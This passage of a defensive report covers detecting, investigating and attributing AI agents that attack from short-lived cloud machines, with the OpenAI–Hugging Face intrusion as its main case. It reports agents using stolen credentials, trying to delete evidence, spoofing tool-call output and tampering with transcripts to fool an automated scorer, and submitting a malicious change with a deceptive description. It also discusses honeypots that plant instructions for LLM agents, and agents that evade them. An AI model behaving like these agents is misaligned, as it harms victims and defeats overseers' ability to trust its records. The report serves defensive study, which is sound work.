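Nadji and colleagues' laboratory method would also be less reliable for AI agents, because they may improvise. Defenders would have to repeat the test many times with different services missing, and would get a list of likely fallbacks rather than a complete one.

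Like peer-to-peer botnets, agents that work together may be vulnerable because they cooperate with strangers. OpenAI's agents acted on messages from anyone who could write to the package store. Defenders with access to such a store could watch it, and perhaps post false information to isolate the agents from one another. But the agents might notice the deception, and they would be harder to fool if they checked a cryptographic signature on each message. By 2012, the operators of every active peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues studied were already signing their commands.

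If the agent rents disposable machines, defenders avoid the slow work of contacting the owners of infected computers. They still have to remove the agent's accounts, credentials and notes.

A more important advantage for defenders is that an agent running its own capable model needs GPUs. A botnet can run on routers and webcams, and the four botnets disrupted in March 2026 had millions of these devices, so the agent would have far fewer replacement machines than a botnet operator does. Cloud and payment companies could help limit that supply further. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, Google, Oracle and PayPal, among others, for their help against the four botnets.

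If the agent uses a hosted model, the company hosting the model can cut the agent off, as network providers cut off McColo. Because that company receives every request the agent sends to the model, it may be able to map the agent's activity better than a crawler can map a botnet. But if the model's weights are public, the agent can move to another company that hosts the model, as spammers moved to other hosts after McColo went offline.

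## How can an agent that keeps changing machines be noticed?

Security teams have long shared lists of bad internet addresses and fingerprints of bad files. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. Both lists work only if the attacker reuses the same machine or program. An agent on disposable machines may give up an address within minutes, and an old list may then block the next customer who is assigned that address.

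Agents can also replace files quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested the group's malware against security products. If a product detected the malware, the agents rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. The group then put the new version on disposable servers for its next operation.

Defenders do better with things that stay the same when the machine changes:

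| What persists | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Many machines use one access key | Cloud provider, attacked organisation, model provider |
| Order of control-plane calls | Someone uses a key to check its permissions, list the stored secrets and fetch one | Cloud provider and the customer who owns the account |
| Reused code | Every new container starts with the same script | Cloud provider |
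| Timing | A new container starts seconds after the last one ends, day and night | Cloud provider |
| Payment details | Twenty accounts share a card | Cloud provider, model provider |
| Destinations | Containers in three countries all fetch the same page of notes | Network operator, the site with the notes |
| Spending | A small customer suddenly rents GPUs around the clock | Cloud provider, model provider |

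An agent can change most of these, but usually not as easily as it can change its address, and it can't stop contacting its target without giving up the attack.

### The Marimo intrusion

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into an internet-connected server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a web browser. Within 30 seconds of connecting, the attacker was searching the server for credentials, and found two for cloud services. The attacker used these to fetch a login key from the victim's secrets store at Amazon, entered an internal server with it, and copied a database in less than two minutes. Sysdig says the whole attack took under an hour, but its timeline covers 69 minutes, including a 48-minute pause before the first cloud request.

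The attacker sent 12 requests to Amazon's cloud in 22 seconds through Cloudflare Workers, a serverless service, and they arrived from 11 IP addresses. Counting requests by address would have revealed little, because no address sent more than two. Grouping them by credential would have revealed one or two keys in use from 11 addresses almost at once, which is much harder to explain as legitimate use. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, offers a detection rule for this pattern.

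Clark concludes that a language model was composing the commands during the attack, and gives four reasons:

- The attacker copied specific database tables, although nothing on the server identified the application they belonged to.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among commands that arrived about every ten seconds from six addresses.
- The commands were laid out for a program to read, with markers between results and limits on the length of the output.
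- Passwords and names from earlier results reappeared in later commands.

He accepts that a careful programmer might lay out commands this way, and that a script could reuse earlier results, but he relies on all the signs appearing together within 113 seconds. The first sign looks weaker than he suggests, because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying one. Still, reading that list and acting on it so quickly points to software.

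A language model probably wrote the commands. But Sysdig saw only the attacker's activity, so it could not tell which model it was, or whether a person had picked the target and was supervising.

### Ten million launches a day

A cloud provider has the best view of the machines, through its control plane, and it can measure the traffic going in and out of them. It usually can't tell what a program inside a customer's container is doing, and it has no records from rival providers. If the agent uses a stolen key, the account and payment card belong to the victim, so the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used.

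Even a very accurate detector has trouble here, because nearly all launches are innocent. Suppose a provider handles 10 million launches a day, of which 100 belong to the agent. The detector flags 99% of the agent's launches and only 0.1% of everyone else's:

true alerts = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alert in 102 is genuine. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the provider needs more than 100 analysts working only on alerts. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector would have to flag only one innocent launch in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

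Grouping the alerts by account helps far more than a modest improvement to the detector. Suppose the provider has 100,000 innocent accounts that each launch 100 machines a day, and the agent spreads its launches evenly over five accounts. An innocent account then produces a false alert about once every ten days, while each of the agent's accounts produces about 20 alerts a day. If analysts look only at accounts with three or more alerts in a day, they will check about 20 accounts instead of 10,099 launches. These will include all five of the agent's accounts and about 15 innocent ones that reached the threshold by chance. With a threshold of five alerts, any of the 100,000 innocent accounts would reach it by chance only about once in five months.

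This calculation assumes that false alarms are scattered at random, which they are not. A company that tests its clients' security, or runs thousands of coding agents, may set off the detector every day. The provider can check such a customer once and exempt it, but the exemption also covers anyone who steals that customer's key. Large customers also need a different threshold, because an account with 10,000 launches a day would average ten false alerts.

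An agent could avoid the threshold by using each of 100 accounts for a single launch. The provider would then have to group accounts by behaviour, looking for those that share a payment card, start their containers with the same script or become active one after another. The agent would first have to get all 100 accounts past the provider's sign-up checks.

### Inside the attacked organisation

An attacked organisation sees what the agent does to its systems, whichever machine the agent is using, but not the other victims or the accounts used to rent the machines.

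Drawing on the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic advises organisations to look for what an attack does rather than for particular tools. Warning signs include a data-processing program suddenly opening a command shell, software collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new program contacting an unfamiliar site. Clark gives similar advice because an agent can write different commands for each target but still has to read the data it wants to steal.

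Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. Hugging Face's responders saw them repeat actions that had already worked and follow a skilled break-in with a malformed command. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret other alerts, not to block activity automatically. These mistakes may become less common as models improve.

Failed attempts are also useful evidence. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, according to Fortune (2026), and systems often record refused requests. Elastic has several rules that detect refusals, such as when a program's account requests an action it doesn't have permission to take. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends watching for program accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

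An agent that keeps changing machines is hard to notice because there is so much evidence to sort through. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and found the intrusion by linking signals that might have looked minor on their own, but the agents still had most of a weekend inside its systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Someone then has to act on the signal, and no one acted on OpenAI's port-sweep alert in June.

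### Decoys for agents

An organisation can avoid much of the base-rate problem by planting fake systems and credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A honeypot is a fake system meant to attract attackers. A decoy credential, sometimes called a canary, is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early honeypot, a fake server that Palisade Research ran to catch AI agents. The server displayed instructions addressed to language models. Ordinary attack software ignores such instructions, and a person who followed them would usually take longer than the 1.7 seconds that agents typically needed in the researchers' tests. Over about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts, 8 of which appeared to come from AI agents. At least one of those eight probably came from a person, because the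 commands were often more than ten seconds apart.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Fourteen had followed the instructions, and three of those had also passed the speed test. The fourteen amount to about one possible agent per million interactions, a tenth of the rate in the cloud example. But the honeypot would have missed any agent that ignored the instructions, so the true number could be much higher.

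Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested what decoys add to ordinary security. In his first trial, an agent ignored every decoy because it found a real key that the test system had leaked. He then ran 60 sessions with a small model, which he told where to look:

| What the agent found | Sessions in which it stole the records | Sessions in which the system caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
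| Nothing, because he had fixed the leak | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy made the attempt detectable. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a decoy login made the system refuse the attacker's otherwise valid key within about 0.3 seconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

Ghifiardi also found a kind of false alarm that matters more as companies use more agents. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but tried the decoy key instead, and the system cut it off. He therefore suggests responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used. His models were small and attacked a single test system, so the catch rate may be different for stronger agents.

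A decoy can also help identify the model behind an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that offered valuable credentials but required visitors to name their model and write a short justification for each request. In 89% of runs, the agent gave its model's true name at some point. Some agents also gave false names, and one tried 41 different names. When no believable name appeared, the researchers compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time.

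An agent's behavior can reveal which scaffold it uses. Some scaffolds hide part of any password before the model reads it, so an agent that later tries to log in with a shortened password reveals that it uses one of them. Scaffolds also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. Tests of this kind identified the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs.

A victim who could identify the model behind an attack would know which company to call. Hugging Face did not know this in July 2026. Identifying the model from its writing might not have helped Hugging Face much, though, because an unreleased model powered most of the attack and no outsider had samples of its writing. A match also does not establish guilt, since the same model and scaffold may have millions of legitimate users.

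Attackers can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that recognised common honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% of the time when its instructions explained what to look for. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes a test of a decoy industrial controller against 2,400 attacking agents. The agents that escaped its methods were cautious, attacking little and revealing little about themselves. Such agents also do less harm per hour, so defenders benefit somewhat even when they don't catch them.

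### Traffic that looks ordinary

A network operator, such as an internet provider or a company's own network team, sees which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. Encryption hides the contents, and the operator usually can't tell which cloud customer is using an address.

The start of an encrypted connection still gives some information about the software that made it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which studies detection by websites, reports that three conventional web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) each had distinctive and stable connection fingerprints across 30 visits. The study combined such fingerprints with behaviour on the page to tell AI agents, crawlers and people apart. This can show that a visitor is an agent, but many agents browse for legitimate customers.

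An agent's traffic is hardest to spot when it goes to ordinary web services, such as the text-sharing sites that OpenAI's agents used. From outside, it looks like an encrypted connection to a site that thousands of people use every day. A list of bad domains won't include the site, and the Holz score applies to the domain, not to individual users. Blocking the site would also cut off its other users.

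The operator can instead consider which machine is connecting. An engineer's laptop may contact a text-sharing site every day, but a payroll database doesn't need to. Elastic suggests looking for a machine's first contact with an unusual site, especially just after a program on it has encoded data or split it into pieces. A container that runs for five minutes has no history to check against, so the operator has to compare it with earlier containers that did the same job or belonged to the same account.

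Connections to AI services present a similar problem. An agent's scaffold must contact a model somewhere, but the coding tools on many office computers also contact models. Elastic offers a rule that records these connections, and the company advises customers to treat the results as background information, not as a sign of attack.

Some organisations overlook DNS because computers need it to find other sites. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked normal web traffic but allowed DNS lookups, which Check Point used to carry data out and commands back in. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. A sandbox's owner can watch for this by recording DNS lookups as well as web connections and checking for long or constantly changing names under one domain, which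 are unusual.

### What the model provider sees

The model provider sees the most in case (a), because it receives the agent's instructions and the results of its commands across every cloud company the agent uses, but it sees nothing in cases (b) and (c).

Users sometimes reveal information that no victim could see. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to write and polish internal work reports that revealed the precautions they were taking.

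More often, each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any one conversation. A hacking agent is similarly hard to detect, because a request to test a password or read a database could come from a system administrator.

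Providers use automated classifiers to flag suspicious requests, and human investigators to work out how those requests are connected. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account used 16 techniques, but the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with the researchers' risk score.

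The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts, but it stood out because its scaffold let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chains of activity. In the Marimo attack, too, the sequence of commands revealed more than any single command.

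The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so the share of misuse that Anthropic misses can't be calculated from them. The count in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, has the same limitation. Neither company reports a false-alarm rate with its count, but false alarms do happen. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on itself, commercial models' safety filters blocked some of its requests.

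Stolen keys make misuse especially hard to detect, because the provider associates the requests with an innocent customer. Anthropic describes criminals who used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests mixed with the owners'. The provider may notice that the requests made with a key have suddenly changed in language, time of day or purpose, and the owner may notice a larger bill.

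The grouping that helps a cloud provider also helps to find fake accounts. Anthropic traced one campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities to train other models. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is fewer than 900 each on average, which a busy software team might send. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators moved to another. Anthropic now looks for shared technical details and tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, instead of banning them one at a time. This campaign's purpose was not hacking, but an agent with many accounts would be just as hard to find by examining each account separately.

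Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different models for different parts of a job. Two organisations can connect their evidence through a detail they both hold. OpenAI (2025) describes an attacker who registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The address was in OpenAI's sign-up records and in the inboxes of people who received the messages.

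## What evidence survives when the machine is gone?

Deleting a container destroys most of what was inside it, but other companies' records of it can last for months. The cloud company keeps a record of the orders that created and deleted the container, and the sites the container contacted may keep its requests. From these records, an investigator can often work out when the container existed, which account ordered it and which sites it contacted. Learning what the program inside was doing between those contacts is much harder.

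### What disappears first

Investigators try to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, following a ranking called the order of volatility. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) lists the contents of the processor first, then memory and running processes, then temporary files and the disk. Logs stored on other machines come last, along with archived copies, because they survive longest.

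An ordinary server's disk may keep its data for years after the server is powered off. On ephemeral compute, the memory, processes and local disk usually vanish together when the customer deletes the instance. An investigator who arrives after that has to start with evidence stored outside the instance.

Losing a machine's memory is especially damaging because it may hold the only readable copy of something, such as the key to an encrypted file. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes hundreds of files that OpenAI's agents stored on Hugging Face during the July attack. HiddenLayer's researchers could not read a significant portion of the recovered programs because the agents had encrypted them.

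Kubernetes, which many companies use to run large numbers of containers, gained a feature in 2022 that copies a running container's memory and files without stopping it. But somebody has to request the copy while the container still exists. In the opening example, the retailer's analyst noticed the probes 29 minutes after the agent deleted its first container.

Serverless providers often save time by reusing the container from one request to serve the next, so an intruder can leave something behind in one request and use it in another. An investigator who reads the log one request at a time will miss the connection. *ALASTOR* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that records both the requests a function handles and its low-level actions, such as opening files. It sends these records to a central store and joins them into a graph of what led to what. In a test on an online-shop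 application, the system added about 14% overhead.

The US standards institute NIST treats such gaps as a planning problem. Its *Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (SP 800-201, 2024) helps an organisation identify which known obstacles to an investigation affect each function of its cloud system. With disposable machines, one obstacle is that the customer can delete the evidence along with the machine. The organisation can then decide which records to start keeping. It has to do this before an intrusion, because investigators can't recover records that were never made.

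### What cloud companies keep

The three largest cloud companies record orders to their control planes automatically. Their documentation gives these standard settings for the records that customers can see:

| Record | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to create, change or delete resources | On, 90 days | On, 400 days | On, 90 days |
| Reads of stored files | Off | Off for most services | Off |
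| Network connections | Off | Off | Off |
| Name lookups (DNS) | Off | Off | Off |

Customers who switch on the other records generally pay to store them and choose how long to keep them. Billing records usually last longer than the rest, so they can show that an account was renting machines on a certain date even after the detailed logs have expired, but they often give only hourly or daily totals.

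The optional records help most when an agent has hijacked a legitimate customer's account and the customer had already enabled them. An agent that opened the account itself has no reason to enable them, so the investigator depends on whatever records the provider keeps for its own purposes and on a prompt legal request to preserve them.

Even the control-plane record can miss short-lived activity. If a customer rents a few large machines and starts thousands of containers on them through Kubernetes, the provider's control plane records the machines but not each container. Kubernetes keeps its own history of events, but only for one hour by default. It also has a more detailed audit log, which Amazon leaves off unless the customer enables it. Amazon records the creation of a serverless function by default, but not every run.

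### Nine minutes, reconstructed

Suppose everyone involved helps the investigator in the opening example, and the first cloud company kept its network records. The table shows what she can then learn about the first container.

| Time | Surviving record | What it establishes | What she cannot know from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The first cloud company's control-plane log | One account's key ordered the container | Whether the account's owner, a thief or an agent was using the key |
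| 14:02–14:11 | The cloud company's network records | The container's connections, with their times and sizes | The contents of encrypted connections |
| 14:02–14:11 | The retailer's web log | Each page or function the container probed | What the program did with the replies |
| 14:11 | The text-sharing site's log and the page itself | The container's address uploaded the notes | Whether the notes are complete or true |
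| 14:11 | The control-plane log | The same account ordered the deletion | The contents of memory and disk at that moment |
| 14:12 | The second cloud company's log and the text-sharing site's log | A new container started and fetched the same page | Whether the same agent controlled it |

An investigator can infer that one agent used both containers, because the second container fetched the notes the first had left on a public page within a minute and continued the same probing. But another agent could have found the page and taken over the work. To settle this, the investigator needs the log of the agent's scaffold, which ran outside the containers, or the model company's record of the requests.

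A small clock error can lead an investigator to the wrong customer. If a retailer's clock is two minutes fast, a probe sent at 14:10 appears in its log at 14:12, when the cloud provider may have given the sending IP address to someone else. Many containers may also share one public address. The provider then needs the source port number to tell their connections apart, and many web servers don't record it.

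### Saving a copy in time

Cloud customers can schedule snapshots, which are copies of a machine's disk, but backup schedules rarely catch a disposable machine. A machine that runs for nine minutes has a 15% chance of being caught by an hourly snapshot and about a 0.6% chance of being caught by a daily one. Snapshots also leave out the machine's memory, and many containers have no separate disk to copy.

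Copying every instance before deletion would be impractical. A provider with 10 million launches a day, as in the earlier example, would collect 10 petabytes a day even if each copy were only one gigabyte. Amazon's GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, can instead copy a virtual machine's disk and scan it for malware when it detects suspicious behaviour, though by default it doesn't keep the copy after the scan. Copying on an alert works only if the alert comes before the agent deletes the machine.

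Telemetry, which the machine sends to a separate store as it works, suits short-lived machines better. Useful records include each program that starts, each connection and each change to an important file. If a container sends its records once a minute, one that runs for nine minutes loses the records of at most its last minute, or about 11% of its running time. One that runs for less than a minute may send nothing, and by Sysdig's 2025 count most containers lasted a minute or less.

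The credential a machine uses to send its records should let it add to the store but not change or delete anything. Otherwise an agent that takes over the machine can alter or erase its earlier records. The software that collects the records is also safer outside the container, although an agent that breaks out onto the host machine may still be able to stop it.

### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

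Hugging Face was fortunate that the hijacked Modal environment the agents used as their outside base was still available when the company responded. According to a passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. They then compared those logs with records from the company's own systems.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) sorts the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. On average, the agents took one recorded action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. They may have taken more, because the count includes only actions that left a record Hugging Face could find.

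Using two sets of logs made the reconstruction more reliable. The commands in the agents' logs show what they tried to do, and Hugging Face's own logs show how its systems responded. Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would have had to infer more of what the agents did from the effects.

Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the days a person would have needed to read so much material.

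Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading models through commercial services. The services' safety filters blocked the attacker's commands and malicious programs it submitted, because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, open models helped decipher most of the programs the agents had split up and encrypted.

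METR ran into the same obstacle when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident, and OpenAI gave it access without the filters. A victim that does not yet know whose model attacked it would struggle to arrange such access over a weekend. Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a model before an incident is therefore sound, at least for organisations that can afford the hardware. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on a real attacker's files.

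### What the agents left in public

In September, outside investigators found another large collection of evidence on the open web, which they described in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Three of them worked on Parse, a startup product that OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. While looking into that attempt, they found that agents had used a link-shortening service to store pieces of programs. Each link contained one piece and the address of the next link.

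The agents had created almost a million of these links. Over two weeks, the investigators scanned millions of the service's links, followed the chains and rebuilt more than 80,000 programs or other payloads. The agents had encoded them in hundreds of ways, and the keys to some encrypted pieces appeared only in other chains.

The links had been public for more than two months. Swarm traces reports that Hugging Face recognised the payloads as duplicates of ones it already had, but had not known about this list of links. The collection therefore confirms and fills out Hugging Face's account, but its 80,000 payloads should not be added to the 17,600 actions.

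Other copies survived because ordinary services had made them automatically. HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage, and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. Hugging Face had also sent all the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, where researchers with a subscription can still get them. *Further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* reports that an unrelated public dataset had automatically collected some of the agents' programs. An agent that deletes its own files can't reach these copies and may not detect them.

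Public evidence can also be dangerous. According to HiddenLayer, the repositories contained a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents uploaded it, and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone watching could have taken them. *Further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* describes stopping the investigation when exposed keys were found and contacting Hugging Face. Swarm Traces removed credentials and personal data from the dataset it published.

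*Swarm traces* reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits. METR saw agents try to edit or delete entries on their message board, but did not see any succeed. One program described in *Further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* removed a credential from its own output, probably so that an automatic scanner would not find and cancel it.

These attempts are weak evidence of how well an agent could hide from investigators if that were its aim. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and METR found that when they tampered with their transcripts, their stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer. HiddenLayer also found that the agents usually encrypted stolen secrets but left status messages readable, and it got most of the system names in its report from those messages.

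Public records don't seem to be enough to trace the Hugging Face attack fully, although *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security researchers, calls the activity of OpenAI's agents in 2026 fully traceable through them. HiddenLayer's files cover less than nine hours and contain nothing about how the agents first got in, and investigators learned the agents' reasons mainly from transcripts that OpenAI held privately.

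Fetterman argues more persuasively that the public trail was so large because the agents' restricted environment forced them to improvise with public services. Criminals can build their own infrastructure and leave less behind. Their systems may still leave some of the same traces, such as bursts of commands separated by pauses while a model reasons, and labels that show how agents divided the work.

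### How two investigations became one

By 19 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence of the same attack. OpenAI was investigating an intrusion into its package store. A file from an earlier test run led OpenAI's staff to the account at Organization 1 where the agents had been storing files.

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from the account. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Willison points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility for that intrusion through this routine request.

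The matching credentials alone did not prove the connection, because agents had taken many of theirs from public places, and an unrelated attacker could have found the same leaked keys. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use both.

An investigator may not recognize the significance of a hostname or account name they have never seen before. The two companies missed the connection when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, before both had specific details to compare. Companies could find such matches sooner by exchanging lists of suspicious accounts and hostnames early, though a public list might warn a human attacker.

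The Organization 1 files were available because OpenAI had arranged to preserve them as well as remove them from public view. It had also saved a copy of the package store before rebuilding it in early July. Leaving the evidence in place would have been risky because later agents could have reused it, as they reused the leftover keys on 19 July.

### Can investigators trust the records?

An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to falsify what the machine reports. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In these, the agent appeared to run one command while the system ran a different one, or nothing, and returned false output. METR calls this spoofing a tool call. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests.

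METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. Its automated search missed spoofing by the agent that started the main message board, and more skilful spoofing would be harder to find.

OpenAI says that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

These statements can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the system wrote it. The transcripts OpenAI supplied, in which METR found false output, would then be accurate records of false replies.

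Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. But METR guesses that a grader checking how agents solved their tasks would have read transcripts like those METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its findings, and checking the report's claims was outside its remit, so no outsider has settled the question.

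The first explanation seems more likely, but it means OpenAI's reassurance covers less than it appears to, because a monitor that reads an unaltered log could still be wrong about which command ran. Two things limited the damage in this case. The agents' preparations for spoofing were visible in their transcripts, so an investigator could tell where a transcript stopped being reliable. The agents also made little effort to hide their written reasoning, where they discussed their deception openly.

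The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so METR had to estimate when individual actions happened. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of those actions. To find out how much activity was missing from the transcripts, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the missing activity came from containers that had reset and lost recent work.

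METR's copy of the board also dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained powers that might have let them change it. METR thinks tampering is unlikely to have affected the record much, because the agents had little reason to tamper, but cannot rule it out. Defenders can detect changes made after a record arrives by having a separate system compute a fingerprint of it on arrival. A fingerprint would not expose a spoofed tool call, because the output was already false when the system recorded it.

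### Mistakes by the AI analysts

Both investigations depended on AI to read the evidence, and METR was unusually frank in its report about the problems with doing so. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model service in six days, and its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Its staff could check only a small part of that analysis.

The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the staff did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while drawing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst suggested that the first might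 have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators, though METR found no specific case of this. Hugging Face avoided that conflict by using another company's model, GLM-5.2. That model can still make ordinary mistakes, and Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure does not give an error rate.

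METR's broad findings are more reliable than its detailed accounts of individual agents. Staff could check that the board existed and how large the activity was against OpenAI's files and the surviving public traces. But an explanation of why one agent acted as it did may rest on a single AI summary of a transcript millions of words long. METR says a careful person would have avoided most of the mistakes in these summaries, but that people could not have read so much in the time available.

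### From the machine to whoever is responsible

Attribution becomes less certain as an investigator moves from the machine to the account, the model and the operator (the person or organisation running the agent).

Even when the cloud company can match a machine to an account, the account holder may not be the culprit. The Modal customer whose environment OpenAI's agents used was another victim of the attack.

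Evidence about the model is mostly indirect unless its provider helps. On 16 July, Hugging Face could identify only the likely kind of scaffold, one built for security research. Among the attacker's programs, HiddenLayer found correctly built encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials, both from the same operation on the same day. It warns against judging an attacker's ability from a sample of its tools.

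Counting the attackers can be just as hard. The programs described in *Further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* fell into two styles, each linked to different accounts. Investigators could not tell whether they came from two groups of agents or from one group that had improved its methods. A change of style is even weaker evidence of a different attacker with agents than with people, because one model can write in many styles and agents readily copy each other's programs.

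A model company can better identify the session behind an attack by comparing the times of the attack with its own records. Suppose the retailer recorded 10 probes, each of which should have come a few seconds after a reply from the model. If an unrelated session has a one-in-five chance of matching each probe, it has about a one-in-10-million chance of matching all 10. Among 10 million sessions, about one would match by accident. With 20 probes, an accidental match would be extremely unlikely.

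This assumes the matches are independent. A busy agent that receives a reply every few seconds would match almost any series of probes, and a model may write one program that sends hundreds of probes. So the company would use timing to narrow its search, then look for the retailer's name or the text of the probes in the remaining sessions.

Identifying the operator requires evidence about people and organisations, such as contracts, payments, instructions and records of who could have stopped the agent. In the July attack, logs could show that the agents belonged to OpenAI, but whether the company was reckless or broke the law depends on what its staff knew and did.

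### What identifiers would add

Like Dietterich, several researchers want agents to identify themselves when they use other people's services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that could tell a website it is dealing with an agent and give details such as the underlying model and who is responsible for the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a credential that records which person authorized the agent and what it was allowed to do.

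An issuer could make an identifier hard to forge by signing it cryptographically. The agent's software would sign its requests with a secret key, and the receiving website would check the signature with the matching public key. The retailer in the opening example could then find out which company to call from its own log, instead of tracing an address through a cloud provider.

OpenAI's agents created a limited form of identification for themselves. *The agents used better integrity primitives* reports that at least 19 agents posted public keys on the message board, and that 429 of its roughly 63,000 messages were eventually signed. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one obeyed a signed message without checking it. The agents also accepted each key the first time they saw it. Valid signatures could therefore show that two messages came from the same keyholder, but not which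 model or test run that keyholder was. A useful identifier needs a trusted issuer to link the key to a specific model and run.

Identifiers would mainly help with agents whose operators want to follow the rules, including well-meaning companies whose agents act in ways they didn't intend. A criminal running an openly published model could leave the identifier out or steal one. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent can pretend to be a person or use a stolen login, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A missing identifier would become suspicious only once most legitimate agents carried one.

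A developer can get some of the benefit inside its own systems without waiting for a common standard. OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the package store, so it could not show which agent had written a message. A separate credential for each sandbox would have shown this, at least until an agent posted its credential on the message board for others to use.

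## What can a cloud provider do about an abusive customer?

A cloud company can delete any machine on its own systems and close the account that ordered it. It usually warns the customer first, because the account's owner may not know anything is wrong. Warning first works much better for a hacked website than for an agent that changes machines every ten minutes.

### From report to suspension

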